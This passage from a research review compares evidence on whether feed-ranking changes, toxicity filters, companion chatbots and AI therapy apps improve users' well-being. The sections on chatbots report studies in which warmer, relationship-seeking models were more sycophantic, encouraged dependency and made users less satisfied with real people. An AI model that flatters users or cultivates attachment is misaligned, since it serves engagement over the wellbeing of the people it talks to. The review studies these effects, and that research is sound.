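- **Uprank Bridging** moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** did the same, and also moved down insults, attacks on people's identity and moral outrage.
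- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions.
- **Diverse Approval** replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable.
- **Add News** inserted news from 95 credible sources with a range of political views, matched to the user's interests.

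Posts loaded after the same delay for everyone, including the control group, so slower loading couldn't explain the results. The researchers had planned to average the effects of all five rankings.

| Outcome | Average effect of the new rankings |
|---|---|
| Index of hostility between parties | −0.027 SD |
| Gap between warmth towards own party and the other (100-point scale) | −1.5 points |
| Trust in people generally (100-point scale) | +1.7 points |
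| Index of experiences on the platforms | −0.038 SD |
| Active time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Active time on Reddit | −0.2 minutes a day |
| Active time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |
| Well-being (WHO-5) | No detectable effect |

The rankings also had no detectable effect on news knowledge, empathy with the other party or support for political violence.

Four of the five designs aimed at reducing polarization, and on average the rankings reduced it slightly, by 1.5 points. That is about as much as the gap between the parties has grown every two and a half years in recent decades. Only Add News (−0.044 SD) and Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic (−0.042 SD) had individually significant effects. Add News was the one design meant to teach people more about current events, and it reduced polarization without detectably increasing that knowledge.

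Users' experiences got slightly worse. The researchers asked whether, in the last two weeks, people had made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, seen something that affected them badly, or seen something they thought bad for the world. Add News lowered the combined score by 0.068 SD and Challenging Stereotypes lowered it by 0.064 SD. Both showed people posts from accounts they didn't follow, which may have displaced posts they valued. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's blog post *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* adds that the team had no real chance to test the rankings with users first, and that news about the other side may be "kind of a downer".

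The lack of an effect on well-being is somewhat informative. The reported significance levels imply that the trial could reliably detect changes of about 0.04 SD in polarization and experience. If it measured well-being about as precisely, it would probably have detected an effect as large as that of quitting Facebook. But only 3,739 people answered the final survey, and the extension couldn't alter feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Averaging over five quite different rankings could also hide a benefit from one and a harm from another.

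Stray and colleagues expect larger effects on polarization if a platform used such a ranking for everyone, partly because people who write posts would adapt to it. Facebook's experience suggests that writers do adapt, though its engineers didn't foresee how.

### Hiding toxic posts

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used a similar extension to test whether people would feel better if the nastiest posts disappeared. They scored posts and comments with Google's Perspective software, which predicts what share of readers would call a text toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or likely to drive someone out of a conversation. For 60% of participants, the extension hid anything that Perspective predicted at least a third of readers would call toxic. For half of this group, it also hid posts that treated others as inferior or less than human. Another 20% of participants saw their normal feeds. For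 the remaining 20%, the extension hid a similar share of posts at random.

The experiment ran during the 2024 election campaign and again in the summer of 2025, and the main analysis covers 664 people. The filter cut toxic content from 7.75% of what people saw to 0.05%. After six weeks, however, people with the filter scored 0.15 SD worse than the control groups on an index of anxiety and depression symptoms. Their anxiety scores were 0.7 points higher on the GAD-7, and their depression scores, converted to the PHQ-9 scale, were 1.0 point higher.

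The share of people with at least moderate symptoms on either scale also rose, by 12 percentage points relative to the control groups. About 31% had such symptoms at the start. That rise is large given that average scores changed by about one point, so the averages are probably a safer guide to the size of the harm.

People whose feeds lost random posts had slightly fewer symptoms than those with normal feeds, but the difference was well within what chance could produce. The harm therefore seems to come from losing toxic posts in particular. People in the filtered group were no more likely than the others to say their experience had changed, so they probably weren't reacting to the idea of being in an experiment.

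### Why less hostility might leave people lonelier

Loneliness rose by 0.34 SD in the filtered group, while anger, fear of missing out and beliefs about discrimination barely changed. The researchers think the filter removed companionship along with hostility. If it hides a furious, sweary post by the nurse's sister about her landlord, the nurse sees less anger but doesn't know that she should ring her sister.

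Other patterns fit this explanation. The harm was greater for people whose feeds had more posts from friends and other ordinary accounts rather than public figures and organizations. Symptoms rose by an estimated 0.17 SD among heavy Facebook users and 0.21 SD among heavy X users, but by only 0.01 SD among heavy Reddit users, who mostly read about topics rather than people they know. Democrats and Republicans also did worse than independents, and they lost posts from allies as well as opponents. On Facebook, 48% of the toxic political posts in partisans' feeds favoured their own side, 11% favoured the other, and the rest were unclear.

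The researchers also considered another possible explanation, that encountering rude people makes others feel virtuous by comparison. Participants in the filtered group rated themselves less favourably compared with others, but this result was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested.

The loneliness finding needs some caution because it rests on 342 survey responses, or about 170 people answering twice. The sample is small because the researchers added the questions too late for the first wave's six-week survey. When they included the first wave's answers from a later survey, the estimate fell to 0.21 SD. The comparisons between kinds of users are also only associations, since people with many friends in their feeds differ from others in many other ways.

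The main result is firmer but still imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05 to 0.25 SD. Fewer than half of the 1,394 people who enrolled were included in the analysis, though people in the filtered group were no more likely to drop out than the rest. All of them used social media on a desktop computer, and about 70% leaned Democratic. But the two waves gave similar results, and the harm was still present at twelve weeks, though measured less precisely.

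The best reason to replicate this result is the size of the effect. Hiding less than 8% of what people saw apparently harmed them more than four weeks off Facebook helped others. This could be true, because quitting also reduces envy and wasted time, which a toxicity filter doesn't address. But 0.15 SD is a large effect for such a small change to a feed, and small studies that find significant effects tend to overestimate them.

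### Can both trials be right?

The results of the two experiments seem to conflict, although three researchers worked on both. The ranking trial, which included a feed that moved toxic posts down, found no overall effect on well-being.

One reason may be that the ranking that demoted toxic posts kept them in the feed, whereas the filter removed them. The ranking moved posts by an average of 30% of the length of the list, so a user who kept scrolling could still find an angry post from her sister.

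Averaging could also explain the difference. Suppose demoting toxic posts lowered WHO-5 scores by 0.1 SD and the other four rankings had no effect. Since the five groups were about the same size, the average effect would be only 0.02 SD, too small for the trial to detect. Not detecting an average effect on well-being is therefore weak evidence against the harm that Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found.

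The choice of scale may also matter, because the WHO-5 has no question about loneliness or worry. But it has questions about good spirits and waking rested, and low mood and poor sleep were among the symptoms that worsened most when the extension hid toxic posts, so the WHO-5 should have detected at least part of the same harm. A trial that randomly assigned people to have toxic posts hidden, demoted or left alone, and gave everyone both the WHO-5 and the symptom scales, would show which explanation is right.

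### Turning down the loudest accounts

A third experiment changed whose posts people saw without judging the posts themselves. In *Redesigning Algorithms to Intervene on Social Norm Misperceptions During a National Election*, Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 2,000 users of Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds, one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, as the big platforms do. Another showed the newest posts first. The third limited the influence of the politically extreme accounts that engagement-based feeds usually amplify, so that it better reflected what people on the network were posting.

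Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), from the lead researcher's business school, reports that after the election the engagement feed showed people 57.3% more political posts than the newest-first feed did. People using the engagement feed also overestimated how much the parties disliked each other. The redesigned feed contained less toxic, political and emotionally charged content than the engagement feed, even though its designers hadn't programmed it to filter out any of these.

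Hardly anyone in the experiment engaged with toxic posts, whichever feed they had. A small group of very active users apparently produces most of the clicks on such posts, and an engagement-based feed then shows the posts to everyone else. This weakens the case for using clicks to judge what most users want.

People said they enjoyed Bluesky more with the redesigned feed than with the engagement feed. Northwestern University's press release (2026) is more cautious, saying that the redesign reduced divisive content without hurting users' overall experience. Either way, the redesign reduced hostility without making the experience worse, whereas in the ranking trial less hostility came with a slightly less pleasant experience. The Bluesky redesign may have been easier to like because it mainly reduced the influence of a few dominant accounts, while the least popular rankings in the ranking trial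 brought in posts from strangers.

The experiment can't show whether the redesign made anyone better off. Brady and colleagues asked whether people found Bluesky "positive and fulfilling" and whether they meant to keep using it, but their published list of survey measures includes no scale of mood, loneliness or life satisfaction. Participants in the toxicity experiment didn't notice much change in their feeds either, but their symptoms still got worse. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether users would stay, because participants had to log in twice a day and post, like, share or comment at least three times a week.

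### Which measures caught the harm

Supporters of a general account can fairly say they warned about this. The toxicity filter met its target almost exactly while its users became more anxious and depressed, and a company that tracked only toxic posts would have considered it a success. Facebook's score likewise rose with interactions that its own users often didn't value. Both cases fit the theory that optimizing for one good can reduce other goods that the score leaves out.

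But Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues needed specific questionnaires, about anxiety, depression and loneliness, to detect the harm. In the ranking trial, the general well-being index showed no change, while narrower measures of hostility, trust and experience all did. Broad measures worked better in the deactivation experiments, where people gave up a whole product. These results suggest using a broad measure to decide whether a product is good for people at all, and narrower ones to find out what a change to it has done.

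Supporters of local measures can add that the share of toxic posts describes the content users see rather than their well-being. If the researchers had followed Alexandrova's procedure and asked users what goes well or badly for them online, some might have said they like to know when their friends are angry. The experiment is therefore evidence against using a low share of toxic posts as a proxy for well-being, but much weaker evidence against using a loneliness scale that a company has tested on its own users.

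None of these experiments shows two measures of a person's own well-being moving in opposite directions. When the extension hid toxic posts, anxiety, depression and loneliness all got worse, as we would expect if the scales share a general factor. Loneliness seems to have risen most, which a single factor might not explain, but the estimates are too imprecise to confirm that difference. The clearest conflicts were between users' well-being or enjoyment and other outcomes, such as civility or relations between political parties.

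The ranking trial poses a problem for people who want users to weigh the goods themselves. It produced the kind of profile they ask for, with less hostility and more trust but slightly worse experiences. But much of the benefit of lower hostility goes to other people, and a user who thought only of her own life might reasonably turn the new ranking off. Stray argues that user control is essential but not enough, because choices that are good for each person can add up to a bad result for a community. Most people also leave the settings alone. Companies at a 2020 Partnership on AI workshop said that only one or two percent of their users ever adjusted a control.

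A common unit would make such trade-offs easier to state. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues convert the extra symptoms into lost quality-adjusted life years, which weight time by people's health, and estimate the cost at about $158 per person over six weeks. Comparing that cost with the benefits of a more civil feed would also require a dollar value for a 1.5-point fall in hostility between parties, which no measure of users' own well-being can provide.

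Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest gentler ways to deal with toxic posts. A platform could cover each one with a label and let the user decide whether to open it, or filter posts from friends more lightly than those from influencers and institutions. With labels, the nurse could skip a stranger's insults and still read her sister's post about the landlord. Nobody has yet tested whether labels would spare her the loneliness.

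## Do pleasing conversations improve people's lives? Evidence from chatbots and companions

People generally enjoy talking to chatbots, and a company can measure their enjoyment in seconds by asking them to rate the conversation. If the nurse gives her companion chatbot full marks every morning, the company will want to conclude that the chatbot is doing her good. Several research teams have tested this inference by comparing how much people liked a chatbot with how they were doing days, weeks or months later.

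### Short-term relief from loneliness

The best evidence of a benefit concerns how people feel soon after a conversation. In one experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), talking to an AI companion relieved people's loneliness about as much as talking to another person, while watching YouTube or doing nothing didn't help. People also felt better afterwards than they had expected to, and feeling heard seems to be the main reason. Over a week of using a companion, people's loneliness fell, with the largest drop on the first day.

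Even half an hour of feeling less alone is worth something to the nurse. But a company that asked about loneliness only right after conversations couldn't tell whether the relief lasted.

Researchers at the University of British Columbia looked for a more lasting effect. Each day for two weeks, 296 first-semester students either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend", or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted another person became less lonely, and that the chatbot did no better than the journal. Their loneliness fell by about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

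The researchers assigned the activities at random, so the difference between the groups is good evidence that the activities caused it. It is less clear why they did. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out that the students in the texting group had met briefly in person beforehand, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. The psychologist Nicholas Epley, quoted in Fortune (2026), thinks chatbots can't make people feel known by someone else. A simpler explanation is that a fellow student can become a friend you have lunch with.

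### Liking and wanting

Kirk and colleagues followed people for longer and varied the chatbot itself. They started with Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available language model, and found a pattern in its internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user. Adding this pattern made the model joke, simulate emotions, claim to have had its own experiences, and confide in the user. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The researchers could set the strength anywhere between −1 and +1, and users couldn't change the model's manner through conversation.

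They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with a chatbot set to one of five strengths for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either their own feelings and problems or British policy, and gave half of them a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later.

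The researchers wanted to separate liking (how much people enjoy something) from wanting (how strongly they feel drawn to it). The two usually go together, but in addiction people can crave something they enjoy less and less. To measure liking, they asked people after every conversation how engaging and likeable the chatbot was. Their main measure of wanting was separation distress, which was how strongly people agreed each week that they were sad the conversations were over.

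| Outcome | Relationship-seeking versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was (0–100) | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was (0–100) | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was (0–100) | No detectable difference |
| Mood just after a conversation | +2.5 percentage points |
| Separation distress (0–100) | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot (0–100) | +10.3 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future (0–100) | +5.8 |
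| Emotional health after four weeks | No detectable difference |
| Social health after four weeks | No detectable difference |

These averages don't show how much people's reactions changed. After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired a little of the warm versions and come to like the cold ones more. Developers commonly collect ratings for training after one conversation. A company that chose between the versions this way would greatly overestimate how much people would prefer the warm one a month later.

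Separation distress, by contrast, rose by about 2 points a week on average, and faster with the warm versions. This needn't be a bad sign, since the excitement of a new friendship also fades while the attachment grows. But friends usually come to understand each other better, whereas people felt less understood by the chatbot as the weeks went on, especially by the warm versions. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose access, so some of it may have been ordinary sadness at an ending.

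The researchers also tested attachment through behavior, not just questionnaires. At the end, participants could finish at once or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% said goodbye. People who had talked to it for a month were much more likely to do so than people who had talked to it only once. But participants weren't significantly more likely overall to say goodbye to the warm versions than to the cold ones, so this test supports the attachment finding less clearly than the questionnaires do.

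Liking, attachment and plans for future AI companionship all peaked at a strength of about +0.5, and the warmest version put people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The typical 2025 model behaved like their own model at a strength of about +0.3, and newer models tended to be more relationship-seeking than older ones. If that trend continued, ordinary assistants would approach the strength at which people became most attached.

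### No benefit after four weeks

The extra improvement in mood after talking to a warm chatbot shrank over the month, and neither emotional nor social health differed detectably between the warm and cold versions. The researchers measured each by combining questionnaires into a score. For emotional health, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.05 to 0.05 SD, which excludes even a benefit as small as those in the experiments where people gave up Facebook (0.06 to 0.09 SD). For social health, the estimate was 0.04 SD and the interval reaches 0.10, so a small benefit is still possible.

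People who spent the month discussing their feelings ended up with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than those who discussed policy. This was probably a missed benefit rather than a harm, because compared with people who had only one session, those who discussed policy improved by about 0.09 SD, while those who discussed their feelings stayed about the same.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to versions and topics, so the differences between versions and between topics show causal effects. They recruited the single-session group separately, though from the same pool, so differences from that group could have other causes. If the warm and cold versions helped equally, comparing them would show no difference, and only the comparison with the single-session group would bear on whether a month of either was better than a single session.

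The setting that made the model warmer also made it more sycophantic, so some of the attachment may have come from hearing agreement rather than from warmth.

### How many people became dependent?

Kirk and colleagues also looked at each person's trends in liking and wanting the chatbot. Both rose for 45% of people and both fell for 18%. For 14%, liking rose but wanting did not. The remaining 23% wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers describe as signals of dependency forming.

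Nearly a quarter of users fell into the dependency group, but this doesn't mean they became addicted. The researchers sorted people only by the direction of the two trends, so a tiny fall in liking and a tiny rise in sadness would put someone in that group. Wanting rose for 68% of people and liking fell for 41%. If the two trends were independent, about 28% of people (0.68 × 0.41) would have shown both, which is more than actually did.

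The random assignment gives a better idea of what the chatbot caused. About one more person in every 23 showed the pattern with a warm version than with a cold one. Together with the odds ratio of 1.28, this implies rates of about 25% and 21%. The statistical support is only moderate, because the *p*-value of 0.025 comes from a one-sided test. The effect was larger for people who talked about their feelings with a warm version, as people do with companion apps. Compared with people who discussed policy with a cold version, about one more in every 11 showed the pattern.

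None of this is a clinical measure of addiction. The researchers note that severe dependency means continuing despite real harm, which they didn't see on average. They suggest that heavy use may do more damage by taking time away from better things.

### Advice that people follow

Many people use a general assistant for advice rather than company. Luettgau and colleagues had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most of them were in eight groups that discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and each group's chatbot had different instructions. A ninth group talked about a hobby.

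Two to three weeks later, about 75% of the people who had asked about a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. So did 60% of the hobby group, who had also received advice. People were no more cautious about consequential advice, and more than 60% of those who received it said they had acted on it. These figures are self-reported, and some people may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

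The advice didn't leave people better off than a chat about hobbies. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored about 0.09 standard deviations lower than the hobby group on the researchers' combined well-being measure. By the follow-up the difference was 0.02, which could easily be due to chance. Giving the chatbot personal information about the user helped slightly, but those users still did no better than the hobby group.

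A company looking only at its own users could easily have missed this. People who followed advice improved more than people who didn't, and rated it about one point higher on a five-point scale for making them feel better. But both were equally true in the hobby group. Perhaps people who are ready to change something in their lives both follow advice and start to feel better, whatever the advice is about.

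Expert opinion could have misled the company too. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) asked teachers, fitness coaches, counsellors and others to compare answers to Reddit posts about self-discipline without knowing who had written them. The raters ranked replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the most popular human comment, and the gap widened when they judged likely long-term benefit. Both findings can be true, because advice can be better than Reddit's and still do no more good than a conversation about gardening. Together they suggest that a company should follow up with users rather than rely on experts' predictions.

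### What one combined score can miss

Luettgau and colleagues' combined score measured well-being in general fairly precisely but was much worse at detecting a benefit in one part of life. Only four of the questions about health and well-being came from the sleep scale, so if the chatbot helped the nurse to sleep but changed nothing else, her combined score would hardly change. Averaging over people who had asked about health, careers and relationships would dilute the effect further.

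The researchers separately checked for worsening depression and anxiety by counting people who crossed the threshold for possible illness or whose scores rose by at least two points. About 6% to 8% of people in each group got worse by this measure, with no sign that advice made it more common. This is reassuring about large harms but not small ones, because the hobby group had only about 240 people at follow-up. The trial had a good chance of detecting a difference only if about 12% of people who received advice got worse, against 7% in the hobby group.

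The researchers also ran a filter that blocked potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them. It was rarely needed, since a later review found that only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages were potentially harmful. Everyone in the trial talked to GPT-4o, so the trial can't show whether either kind of conversation was better than none.

### A month of ChatGPT and three weeks of Replika

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. ChatGPT replied in text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and participants discussed personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic (excessive or compulsive) use.

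This version of the paper reports that voice users ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot. But voice made people talk for longer, so comparing people who spent equal time partly undoes the random assignment. The team's abstract for *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), which describes the same trial, more cautiously reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

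People who used the chatbot more each day finished the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and saw less of other people. This is only a correlation. The researchers controlled for how lonely people were at the start, but someone whose best friend moved away in the second week would probably become lonelier and also talk to the chatbot more. On average, both loneliness and time with other people fell slightly over the month. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes.

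Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, or, as a control group, playing word games such as Wordle. They found no significant difference between the groups in loneliness or in social health, a broader measure of how people feel about their relationships and community. After one week and after two, Replika users said they wanted company and support more than the word-game players did, but this difference had disappeared by the end of the study.

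The trial, which 155 people completed, would usually have missed any effect smaller than about 0.45 SD, so it rules out only large benefits and harms. The more humanlike people thought Replika was, the more they said it had helped their relationships with family and friends, and by the last day this correlation was 0.71. But their social health scores showed no such pattern. If a company asked users whether its companion was good for their social lives, the most favourable answers would therefore come from those who saw it as most humanlike.

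### What happens to other relationships

Measuring how someone feels about a chatbot won't show whether it harms them by replacing other people. Some of the best evidence on this comes from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), which reports five studies with 3,075 participants in total. In one, a three-week experiment with a representative American sample, people who talked to a sycophantic chatbot became nearly as likely to take personal problems to it as to close friends and family, and they became less satisfied with their interactions with real people. Yet when offered a choice of chatbot styles, most people preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood.

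In this experiment, the chatbot style people liked best made them less satisfied with other people over three weeks. This result doesn't establish whether they went on to see their friends less.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested whether personalizing a chatbot makes people more attached to it. In this Google DeepMind study, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Depending on the version, the chatbot knew nothing about the user from outside the conversation, remembered earlier conversations, or had a summary of a long survey the user had filled in. People felt closer to the chatbot each day, but personalization didn't increase this effect. Similarly, in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, memory had no detectable effect on how engaging people found the chatbot or on their health.

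After five days, people whose chatbot had no information or only a memory were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice than before. Those whose chatbot had the survey summary showed no such drop. The researchers suggest that a chatbot drawing on a file of facts feels more like a machine, so people are less inclined to treat it as a substitute for a person. Because people were randomly assigned, the difference between the groups is good evidence about personalization, although it was statistically clear only for asking experts. The drop is weaker evidence about the effect of using a chatbot, because nobody spent the five days without one.

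These trials lasted days or weeks. Evidence over a year comes from following people who chose to use companions. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it intensively at the start tended to keep doing so and to use it more for companionship. Those who were still heavily engaged had lower well-being, and the researchers' analysis links this mainly to spending less time with other people in person.

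The associations are small. Someone one SD more engaged with chatbots would be expected to score only about 0.02 SD lower on well-being through the loss of in-person contact. The study can't establish which came first, because the researchers asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, along with current chatbot use and well-being. If the nurse moved to night shifts during the year, she would see fewer people, feel worse and probably talk to her chatbot more, even though the chatbot caused none of these changes. Also, 63% of participants didn't return, mostly because they had left the recruitment platform, and a statistical correction can only partly make up for their absence.

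Another year-long study shows how much a finding can depend on the measure used. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. When people used social chatbots more, they later scored higher on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, chatbot use didn't significantly predict change, but people who felt less connected later used chatbots more.

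Elizabeth Dunn, one of the researchers, thinks the influence probably runs both ways (Association for Psychological Science, *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*). That is plausible, because a broad and stable scale may be slow to show a real change. But a single question is noisier, and a result that appears on only one of the two measures needs replicating before anyone relies on it.

Loneliness may also affect who is at risk. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with few social ties who turn to companions for emotional support. These are the people a company would most want a companion to help. But they may have turned to companions because they were already doing badly.

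### Newer models and heavier use

The largest of these trials used Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o, 2024 models that are much weaker than the ones people use at the end of 2026. A newer model might give better advice, detect sooner that someone is in trouble, or help them change a rota or find a club to join. It might also be better company, and so easier to become attached to. The trials don't show whether the better help or the greater attachment would matter more.

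Greater capability alone may not produce a benefit. Participants in the study by Luettgau and colleagues already received mostly sound advice, and most followed it. In the comparison by Kumar and colleagues, GPT-4o's advice scored better than the newer GPT-5's on every measure except sycophancy. If the problem is that one conversation rarely changes much in a person's life, making that conversation cleverer may not help much. But nobody in these trials had an assistant that could work on a problem for weeks, so the trials provide little evidence about what one could do.

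The evidence is also better for how modest use affects an average adult than for how heavy use affects the people who talk to chatbots most. Participants mostly talked for five to twenty minutes at a time, because researchers had asked and paid them to. People who choose to talk to companions for hours a day may benefit more or be harmed more.

### Why both kinds of measure were needed

If Kirk and colleagues had measured only liking, the warm chatbot would have looked like the better product, but they found no detectable benefit on broad health measures. Luettgau and colleagues likewise found no detectable benefit on a combined score from advice that users followed and often said had helped. Supporters of a general account can reasonably take these results as a success for their approach.

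But a score that doesn't change doesn't show an engineer what to fix, because it would be the same for a harmless pastime as for a product that people increasingly miss without being any better off. Kirk and colleagues could distinguish the two only because they had also asked about separation distress, feeling understood and plans for the future. Similarly, Ibrahim and colleagues found a downside by asking specifically about satisfaction with other people.

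Measures of attachment aren't enough by themselves either. The nurse would be sad if her sister moved abroad, but that wouldn't mean their relationship was unhealthy. Attachment to a chatbot is worrying mainly when it brings no benefit on the broad measures, or when people begin to lose something else. This suggests using attachment and dependence as limits rather than targets. A company could refuse to release a version of its chatbot that made users more distressed at losing it, unless they were also less lonely or otherwise better off.

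The results complicate the case for leaving the decision entirely to users. A month with a warm chatbot made people more inclined to seek AI companionship, while a single session had no detectable effect a month later. This is direct evidence that a chatbot can shape the preferences it then satisfies, as Laukkonen and colleagues had worried technology does. The effect is also a mild version of Parfit's imaginary drug, which gives no pleasure but creates a desire for more of itself. If the company wants to know how much the nurse values her chatbot, it should probably ask her before she starts using it and again after a few weeks without it.

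## When is a symptom scale enough? Evidence from health and well-being apps

People use companion chatbots for many different reasons, so success is hard to define. It is much easier to define for an app that treats depression, because its users have a known problem they want to reduce and clinicians already have a well-tested scale for it. Depression is also bad for people on every major theory of well-being. It feels terrible, hardly anyone wants it, and it interferes with friendship, work and most other things that philosophers list as good for people. If a specific measure is ever enough by itself, it should be enough for these apps.

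### What a threshold adds

Suppose the nurse scores 14 on the PHQ-9, which runs from 0 to 27, and 8 after two months with a therapy app. Her score has dropped below the usual cutoff of 10, and by more than the 5 points that clinicians often treat as relevant. Her doctor can act on this, for instance by holding off on medication. There is no comparable rule for what to do when a person's life satisfaction goes from 6 to 7.

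A user who starts at 2 on a symptom scale whose lowest score is 0 can improve by at most 2 points, however much the app helps. Researchers call this a floor effect, and it can make a good app look useless. If 10 of 100 users go from 14 to 8 and the other 90 stay at 2, the average falls only from 3.2 to 2.6.

The floor restricts only improvement, though, and the colleague's score could still get 25 points worse. So even if a symptom scale can't show whether an app benefits healthy people, it can still work as a limit by showing whether the app is making them depressed.

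Cutoffs can mislead too. If the cutoff is 10, someone whose score falls from 10 to 9 crosses it, while someone whose score falls from 20 to 12 doesn't, despite improving far more. It makes sense to report the average change alongside the share of people who cross the cutoff.

### Four trials

*The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026) tested Mindsurf, which combines an AI conversation partner trained in cognitive behavioural therapy with a mood diary and guided exercises. The researchers recruited 1,964 Mexican women with at least mild distress and gave a random half free access, while the other half had to wait six months.

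*Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 977 distressed Israeli students to twelve weeks of an AI therapy app called Kai, to weekly group therapy, or to a waitlist. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, also by Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, reports very similar results for 995 students, apparently from the same trial, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent evidence.

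*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) compared Therabot, a chatbot built for treatment, with a waitlist among 210 adults who had depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder.

The fourth app, Flourish, is for people who aren't necessarily ill. Its chatbot, Sunnie, suggests activities such as journaling or complimenting someone. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, randomly assigned 486 undergraduates at three American institutions to six weeks with the app or to a waitlist.

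| App | Symptoms, compared with the waitlist | Other parts of life, compared with the waitlist |
|---|---|---|
| Mindsurf (average over six months) | Depression −1.6 points, anxiety −1.0 | WHO-5 +5.3 points; less loneliness; about 10 minutes more sleep a night; 16% fewer missed workdays |
| Kai (after 12 weeks) | Depression −1.9 points, anxiety −2.1; no difference in post-traumatic stress | WHO-5 +8.9 points; life satisfaction up by about half a standard deviation |
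| Therabot (after 4 and 8 weeks) | Fewer symptoms in all three groups of patients | Not among the main outcomes |
| Flourish (after six weeks) | No detectable change in depression, anxiety or stress | More positive feelings, belonging and resilience; less loneliness |

### Did the gains carry over?

Outcomes beyond symptoms improved in the two largest trials. Women with Mindsurf raised their voices in anger less often, exercised slightly more, and were 3 percentage points more likely to be in paid work. They were also about a third more likely to have seen a therapist in the past month, which should reassure people who worry that apps replace proper care. Angelucci and colleagues didn't ask the women about life satisfaction, but it rose in the Kai trial.

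Some of this agreement between scales is weaker evidence than it looks because their questions overlap. The WHO-5 and depression scales both cover energy, interest and sleep, so one improvement can change both scores. The sleep index in the Mindsurf trial even includes the depression questionnaire's question about sleep. Missed workdays are better evidence because the depression scale has no question about them.

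The results also slightly weaken the case for local measures. Mindsurf improved WHO-5 scores by 0.24 to 0.32 SD, depending on the month, and depression scores by 0.27 to 0.31 SD. A company that had used only the general index would have reached the same verdict on the app. But the specific scales did show that Kai failed to treat post-traumatic stress, which the WHO-5 could not have shown. Those symptoms fell by about as much among people on the waitlist as among people using Kai.

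A depression scale alone would have given the wrong impression of Flourish. Cachia and colleagues think depression didn't change because their students weren't already ill and because the app aims to build strengths rather than treat symptoms. A floor effect is plausible, but students also used the app for only about 5 to 20 minutes a week, compared with 82 minutes for Kai. The gains in well-being were small, and the main tests behind them had *p*-values between 0.02 and 0.05. Six of about a dozen outcomes were significant, where chance alone would produce about one false positive, but answers to such questions tend to be correlated, so the six results aren't independent confirmations.

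A smaller trial found the opposite pattern. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT, and a group that only filled in questionnaires, with 185 adults in total. Both chatbots reduced depression, but neither detectably improved anxiety or well-being. The trial was too small to rule out modest gains, but a company with these results could not justify advertising better well-being.

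### How much to trust the trials

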